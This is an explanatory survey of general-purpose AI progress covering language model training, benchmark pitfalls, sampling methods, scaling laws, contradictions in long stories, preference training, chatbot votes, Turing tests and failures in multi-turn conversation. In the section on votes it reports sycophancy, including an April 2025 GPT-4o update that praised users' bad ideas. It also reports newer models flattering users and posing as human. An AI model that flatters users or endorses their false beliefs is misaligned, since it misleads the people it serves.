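# Progress of general-purpose AI in text, conversation, code and video, and what remains unreliable

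## What general-purpose AI is and how its progress is tracked

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, conversing, programming and making images or video, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. It includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the products most people have in mind when they talk about AI today. In 2019 the most advanced language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and could not always count to ten. By January 2025 general-purpose AI systems could write computer programs, make photorealistic images to order and keep up long open-ended conversations, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a survey by 96 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

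The strongest public models of late 2026 are well past that. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it described an engineer who had asked the model for an operating system. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that the model divided the job among as many as 1,000 agents, which finished in about eight days. The resulting system runs on a laptop and connects to a network. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An earlier, unreleased Anthropic model had needed 11 days for the same Fermat task. Franzen reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that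 GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does.

That last title uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often confuse with general-purpose AI. AGI refers to a level of ability. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and thinks Astra likely marks its arrival. "General-purpose" describes only the range of tasks a system can attempt. GPT-2, for example, could attempt many kinds of writing but was bad at nearly all of them.

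### Models and training

The model at the core of these products is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the products, applies a simple rule and passes the result on. The weights are the model's parameters, and the biggest models have trillions of them. Programmers write a training procedure that sets the weights, rather than choosing them by hand.

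A language model is trained on text. Software splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and converts each token into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 2%. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would raise that probability, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. It is designed to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, which is about 3.9 at 2%, 0.7 at 50%, and zero at 100%. The algorithm repeats these adjustments over trillions of tokens. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

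All this takes an enormous amount of "compute", the field's shorthand for the chips, software and data centres that do the arithmetic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the safety survey, report that the largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost around $500 million for computing alone. The initial stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. By their figures, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year. Multiplying the two gives effective growth of between tenfold and thirtyfold a year.

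Developers train general-purpose AI models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast and varied collection of text (and often images and audio). This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. In post-training, developers make the base model more useful. They may show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or, where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, reward correct outputs. Bengio and colleagues found that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a "reasoning model" writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The extra computation can be considerable. The firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that, on its set of test tasks, Fable 5.2 at its highest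 setting produced 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median model's output, and took about 44 minutes per task.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in tokens and produces tokens. It can't open a file or buy a train ticket. To make a usable product, developers combine the model with other software, and the result is called a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters.

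An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many actions in sequence towards a goal. Software called a scaffold makes this possible. It gives the model the user's goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as to run a program. The scaffold runs the program, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished or a limit stops the process. The scaffold may also keep notes for the model, since a long job can involve more text than the model can take in at once (a million tokens for Fable 5.2).

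An agent's performance depends on both the model and its scaffold, so the same model can do better or worse with different tools. In a long chain of actions, mistakes can also affect later steps. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which a simple pop-up advertisement disrupted an agent's entire task.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run each model on the tasks, mark the outputs and report a score, usually the share the model got right. Marking is easy for multiple-choice questions and for code, which a computer can run against tests, but harder for essays or conversation. The Arena leaderboard instead uses people's votes between models' answers to calculate ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, the best models from four companies had ratings between 1,481 and 1,503, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index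 Report 2026* (2026). By the chess formula, a 22-point lead means winning only about 53 votes in 100.

A score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts allowed, which are rarely reported with the headline result. Stanford HAI notes that outside evaluators have sometimes measured worse performance than the developers reported. The test questions can also be wrong. Stanford HAI's index cites a review with "invalid question rates" of 2% to 42%, the highest being for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. However, the accompanying chart labels its axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share confirmed faulty among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious. If so, GSM8K has many bad questions, but 42% is not the rate for the whole test.

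Even a sound benchmark becomes less useful over time. One cause is saturation, which happens when the best models all score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the expected error and close to 0 when it is large relative to that error.

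Suppose the top model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the sample size with its square root, here 100, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. The expected error in the gap is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth-best model had scored 82%, the index would be about 0.01.

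They applied this to 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated, with older ones saturated more often. That count depends heavily on the square root. With all 10,000 questions counted, the error in the example shrinks to 0.4 points and the index drops to almost zero. When the researchers made the same change across their whole set, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. So the finding that older benchmarks are more often saturated looks solid, but the estimate that nearly half are saturated is less certain.

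A benchmark can also become less useful through contamination, when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce answers it would not have worked out. Much of the training text comes from the public internet, where many benchmarks are also published, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose the overlap. In 2025 critics accused Meta of inflating its Llama 4 model's scores, including by training it on test data. Meta disputed the accusation. An obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, but Akhtar and colleagues found that secret tests saturated about as readily as public ones. That might suggest leaked answers aren't the main reason scores bunch at the top, though only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

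### What experts agreed on at the start of 2026

Because single scores mislead in these ways, Bengio and colleagues also summarised in plain words what most experts agreed general-purpose AI could and could not do. Their evidence runs up to December 2025. The two columns below are separate lists, so the items in a row are not pairs.

| Could | Could not |
|---|---|
| Converse fluently in many languages | Carry out multi-day projects independently |
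| Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks | Produce text free of false statements with very high reliability |
| Create highly realistic images and short video clips | Do useful work through robots, such as household chores |
| Solve well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level | Solve maths and science problems that need new insight or long chains of combined reasoning |
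| Help with research, for example by reviewing literature and analysing data | Work as well in languages with far less presence online than English |

Two entries in the right-hand column were out of date by the end of the year. The first was multi-day projects. Bengio and colleagues had extrapolated that agents would finish software tasks of several days, with 80% success, by 2030. The eight-day operating system shows that such a project is possible, though one project doesn't establish a success rate. The second was problems that need new insight, as models began to answer open research questions in mathematics and physics, including the two about black holes.

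The other three weaknesses remain. Models still make false statements. In Stanford HAI's figures from spring 2026, household robots succeeded at only 12% of real tasks, compared with 89% on a simulated test of handling objects, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on robotics evaluations with Fable 5.2. The best evidence on languages is still a study cited in the survey, in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

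Bengio's "cannot" list in January 2025 also included household work, avoiding false statements and multi-day projects, so an entry can seem permanent for a year and then be removed within months. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the survey, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun to publish updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up.

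The right-hand column also doesn't match what people find difficult. Most adults can tidy a kitchen, but very few can do original physics. Researchers call AI ability "jagged" because it is strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones. Stanford HAI's example is that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models may well get better at reading clocks, as they have at other tasks that look easy. The term is still in use. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

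### What "unreliable" means

People call AI unreliable for at least four different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

A system may hallucinate, which means it produces false content, such as a citation to an article that doesn't exist, in the same fluent prose as everything else. It may give inconsistent results, succeeding at a request one day and failing at the same request the next. It may fail on an easy variant of something it can do. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which accuracy on maths problems dropped significantly when researchers inserted irrelevant information. Its output may also pass a test but be no use to the person who asked for it. In one study they describe, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put significant effort into the code's documentation, formatting and general quality before a real project could accept it. This last fault is a large part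 of what they call the "evaluation gap" between test scores and performance in real use.

A check that catches one of these faults can easily miss another. Running a request ten times will expose inconsistent results, but it won't reveal a citation that the model invents the same way every time. A fact-checker would catch that citation but could miss that working code is written in a way no colleague could maintain.

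## How scale made generated text coherent

A language model generates text of any length by drawing one token after another from its predicted probabilities. It computes these probabilities from scores that it assigns to every token in its vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2.

The step from scores to probabilities depends on a setting called temperature. If token i has the score uᵢ and the temperature is t, its probability is

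pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the top token, and near zero the software picks it every time. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

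### Why the likeliest text is bad text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the text to which a model gives the highest probability is not the best text. They gave a version of GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued it with beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. The output soon became the name of a Mexican university, repeated over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model gives to repeating it again, so a loop gets harder to leave the longer it runs.

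Low temperature has a similar effect. In the three-token example, the chance of drawing something other than the top token is 33% at temperature 1 and 13% at temperature 0.5. If the top token continues a loop, the software is much less likely to break out of it at the lower temperature.

Drawing from the full distribution at temperature 1 has the opposite fault. From the same opening, it produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and an expert named Chuperas Omwell. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. If the bad tokens add up to 2% at every step, a 200-token passage has less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all (0.98²⁰⁰). Each bad token drawn also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the rest.

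Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, discards the others and rescales. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.91, so the third is discarded and the remaining probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The size of the set depends on the context, and may be a single token after "the capital of France is" and hundreds after "she opened the door and saw a". An older method always kept the top k tokens, whatever the context. With a well-chosen p, text from nucleus sampling was about as predictable to the model as human writing is, while text from beam search was much too predictable. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding all tokens below a suitable probability can guarantee that every token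 drawn is one that could really come next.

### How attention replaced short memories

Text from early language models quickly drifted off its subject, and better sampling couldn't fix that. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows each sequence of n−1 words in a collection of text. A 3-gram model predicts the next word from the last two, so after "the violinist unlocked the case and took out her" it uses only "out her". Increasing n soon stops helping, because most ten-word sequences never occur in the collection.

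Recurrent neural networks, which came next, process a text in order and keep a running summary of it in a fixed-length list of numbers. Every new token changes the summary, and older details fade. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that a common type, the LSTM, used about the previous 200 tokens, well under a page. In the more distant part of those 200 tokens, word order made little difference to its predictions.

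*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced the running summary with attention. Its design, the transformer, underlies all the language models discussed below. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query, number by number, with the key of each token it may use, and adds up the products to get a score for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula as for token probabilities, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the example above, "her" can give a large weight to "violinist", and could do so just as directly if they were five pages apart. The transformer repeats this in many layers, and training determines which earlier tokens get large weights.

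In a text generator, each token can use only itself and the tokens before it, since the task is to predict what follows. Attention is also limited to the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, which was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and is a million for Fable 5.2. Attention's effect on training turned out to matter just as much as its other advantage, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, while a recurrent network has to work through them one by one. Vaswani and colleagues reported much shorter training times, which made it practical to train larger models on more text.

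### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Researchers track such models by their loss, the negative log-probability of the true next token, averaged over a text:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. Perplexity is exp(L). A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained transformers of four sizes on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, they used only those linked on Reddit with at least three net upvotes. The largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. One of their tests, LAMBADA, consists of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. Another measures perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

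| Parameters | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 22.1 |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 8.6 | 63.2% | 17.5 |

The largest model had half the perplexity of the smallest on Wikipedia and a quarter of it on LAMBADA. Size helped most when the answer depended on text further back. People still did much better, with over 95% accuracy on LAMBADA.

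The samples that made GPT-2 famous, including an article about unicorns in the Andes, were hand-picked. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample took a few tries, and that about half were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. It also listed failures such as repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues also published unselected samples, which give a fairer picture. Given a passage on Muslim Spain, the smallest model went on to write about an emperor of Naples and a King Alfred II of Sweden. GPT-2 stayed on the subject, continuing with the Christian reconquest and correctly naming Granada as the last Muslim state, but it got other facts wrong, such as having a "Ferdinand IX" win the Battle of Poitiers in 1189.

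GPT-3 came out a year later with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. They gave GPT-3 and smaller versions of it the titles and subtitles of real articles, had them write about 200 words, and asked people who had written each text. People were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles. For the full GPT-3, they were right 52% of the time, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People do better with longer passages, according to the same survey, so the result holds only for short articles. People also had no way to know whether the reported events had happened.

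### The scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model 100 times as large would be better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a transformer falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as its size, its training data or its compute grows, as long as neither of the others holds it back. In the form that later researchers use,

L(X) = L∞ + (X₀/X)^α

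X is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the compute, and X₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. L∞ is a floor on the loss, because no model could predict human writing perfectly. The exponent α is small. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes only 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much compute.

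Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models rather than more text. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this in 2022 with a formula with separate terms for model size and data, so a shortage of either limits the result. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that they estimated training compute as about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens. By that rule, the 10²⁶ operations of a very large recent run could train a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, or a model half that size on twice as many tokens.

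The law doesn't explain why a slightly lower loss should make text coherent. The likely reason is that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. Even a small model can learn grammar and stock phrases, and much of its remaining loss then comes from tokens that depend on something further back, such as which character has the key. A larger model can lower its loss by predicting more of those tokens correctly, and the LAMBADA results fit this explanation. The law is also only a fit to past results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats it as a local description because the slope can differ between ranges or settings.

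### Contradictions in long stories

By 2025 the best models could write 9,000 words in one go and stay on the subject, but they still lose track of details. For *Lost in Stories* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues had models from 2025 write stories from 2,000 prompts and used another model, o4-mini, to find contradictions. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. Most of the errors concerned facts and details or the order of events. Typically, a story established a fact about a fifth of the way through and contradicted it before the halfway point. In the two models examined more closely, the probabilities for the next word were more spread out than usual in passages with errors, so software could use that as a cue to check those passages.

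Researchers counted 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and over 3 for the weakest models. These counts are too low, because the researchers' checker found only 55% of the 1,000 errors they planted to test it. Two professional web novelists found 17%, so a human reader would probably miss most such errors too.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used newer models and a different judge, and found about 8 contradictions per 10,000 words when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a whole story in one call. That is about 70 times the rate reported for GPT-5, but the newer model is surely not that much worse. The judges differ in what they report, so only comparisons within one study are informative. GPT-5.6 Luna contradicted itself even though its context window held everything it had written so far,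 so attention does not guarantee consistency.

Wan and Chen also had the model write up to 100,000 words, the length of a novel, chapter by chapter. In one method, the model rewrote a plot summary after each chapter and was given only that summary and an outline to write the next. In the other, it kept a structured record of each character's situation, past events and unresolved plot threads, and could look up earlier chapters. A judge that reads a whole novel misses many errors, so Wan and Chen had it report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

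| Model | Method | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Structured record | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Structured record | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The structured record prevented most of the decline as novels got longer, and it cost $1.32 per novel with DeepSeek's model. But 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words is still about 70 in a book, if the last chapters are typical. Those chapters may have more contradictions than the rest, because they have the most earlier material to contradict.

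Repetition hasn't quite disappeared. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), a study of 8,000 generated stories, excluded several models because they kept repeating themselves, breaking off or switching language.

### The same ideas from different models

A story without contradictions can still closely resemble other stories. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people type into chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They scored the answers' similarity using software that represents each text as a list of numbers, with identical texts scoring 1. For 79% of requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success,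 Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request are similar because they share a topic and a format. They found that even among pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did so under one sampling method, two to three times the share. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the raw scores suggest. Their own results look worse than the original ones in one respect. Jiang and colleagues had described metaphors about time as falling into two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for such a metaphor, 80% of the answers included a river, and no other image reached 20%.

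However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, which is the best evidence so far that the sameness comes from the models and not just from the prompts.

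Changing the temperature did not solve the problem in their tests. That makes sense, since temperature acts on tokens, not ideas, so raising it makes every word choice more random, including the ones that keep a sentence grammatical. Schaeffer and colleagues had some success rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

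## How text predictors learned to hold a conversation

GPT-3 could write a passable news article, but it was poor at conversation. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with similar requests, according to Fortune (2022). This is a reasonable prediction because such a line on a web page could easily come from a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's Jan Leike contrasts this with the answer from InstructGPT, a retrained GPT-3, which began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

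### Training on human comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three steps.

In the first step, researchers trained GPT-3 on good human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. It learned to predict each answer token by token, just as it had learned to predict web pages. The resulting model answered requests, but examples alone don't teach a model which of two decent answers is better.

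For the second step, they collected between four and nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a "reward model", a language model altered to output a single number r for an answer instead of a next token. They fitted it with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

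P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a 1-point lead for A means 73%, and a 2-point lead means 88%. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the contractors chose. This loss is 1.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point below the other, and 0.31 if it scores 1 point above.

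In the third step, the model from step one writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it increases is, on average,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ the probability that the step-one model gave it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the step-one model, and β sets its size. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a rough guide and can give high scores to text nobody would like when that text is very different from the answers it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pre-training text, which limited the damage to GPT-3's other abilities.

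Disagreement among the contractors limited how well the reward model could predict their choices. They agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and the model predicted their choices 72% of the time. For contractors outside its training data, it did so 70% of the time.

After this extra training, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was first given a few worked examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. OpenAI's interpretation is that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which seems right, since GPT-3's training text included plenty about subjects such as the moon landing.

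OpenAI used the same method on conversations to train ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Trainers wrote whole dialogues as examples, playing both the user and the assistant. The model still only continues a text. Chat software keeps a transcript that marks who wrote what, and runs the model on it to produce each new reply. The model's earlier replies are therefore part of its input, which causes problems in long conversations.

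When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI (2022) listed two faults that have persisted. Its answers were often too long, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. When a request was ambiguous, ChatGPT usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking.

### What votes reward

The Arena leaderboard tests conversation by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes before learning their names. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, rescaled to match chess ratings:

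P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. On this scale, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 would be a lead of about 300 points.

The leading models' ratings are so close that the style of their answers can affect their order. In 2024 Arena's operators changed the rating formula to also estimate the effects of differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment is imperfect, since some answers are longer because they explain more.

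Voters may also like being agreed with. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth, and preference training can produce it unintentionally. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the agreeable answer 0.4 points higher. If training fully maximises the quantity given above, it multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.4/β). With β at 0.1, even odds become about 55 to 1, so the model agrees 98% of the time even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

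Real training doesn't go that far, but the original method did little to prevent it. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no "source of truth".

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise users' ideas, including bad ones, and withdrew it within days. The company traced the problem partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Before release, the update had done well in tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it.

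Newer models still flatter. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 16 models' replies at each point in real conversations for undesirable habits, including a flattering tone. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks, and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in longer conversations, largely because they flattered and posed as human far more often there. The later Opus 5.5 came fifth in longer conversations. Opus 4.6 was also the judge, but its 14th place suggests it didn't favour its own replies much. A flattering tone is a separate fault from endorsing false claims, so a model could improve on one but not the other.

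### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a different test of conversation, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran it in 2025 with nearly 500 students and paid online participants. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge chatted by text with a person and a model on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models got a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a character with a particular way of writing. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a baseline.

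| System | Persona prompt | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges who can't tell a machine from a person should pick the machine as the human 50% of the time. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

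The models' success depended on the persona, and Bergen attributes it to human-like mistakes rather than displays of knowledge. By this account, the test now measures how human a system seems, which is narrower than the intelligence Turing had in mind. The result also depends on the judges. San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) mentions a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about the physical experience.

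In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and got the opposite result, with only one participant mistaking the model for a person. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

### Tasks that emerge over several messages

A model can chat convincingly and still be bad at getting work done through conversation. People often begin with a vague request and add the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball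 fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time. GPT-4o mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, with tasks that included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, fell from 97% to 44% on database queries. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the drop.

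Laban and colleagues split the drop into lost ability and added variability. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores across the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model whose good runs score 95 and bad runs 70 would, after those changes, score about 80 on good runs and 27 on bad ones. Models could usually still do the task, but whether they did so varied much more from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points.

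The transcripts point to several causes. Models proposed full solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on those solutions after new details had shown they were wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Long answers made things worse, probably because they contained more assumptions. OpenAI had listed similar faults in 2022. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the root cause is a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of capability, which is consistent with the small loss of aptitude.

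The simulated users never revealed more than one detail per message, which is unusual, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable even when the researchers split an instruction into just two messages.

Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of task and found a drop of 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o.

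A third repeat, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found far worse results. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on four of the six kinds of task. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. Programming held up best, with Luna falling only from 96% to 93%, but on database queries Luna fell from 94% to 43%. Five of the eight models, from the fairly small Gemma 4 to Sonnet 5, scored either 42% or 43% on database queries. Models of such different ability would not normally score so alike, so the way the test splits or scores these tasks may be capping their results. If so, the test itself caused part of the 36-point average drop.

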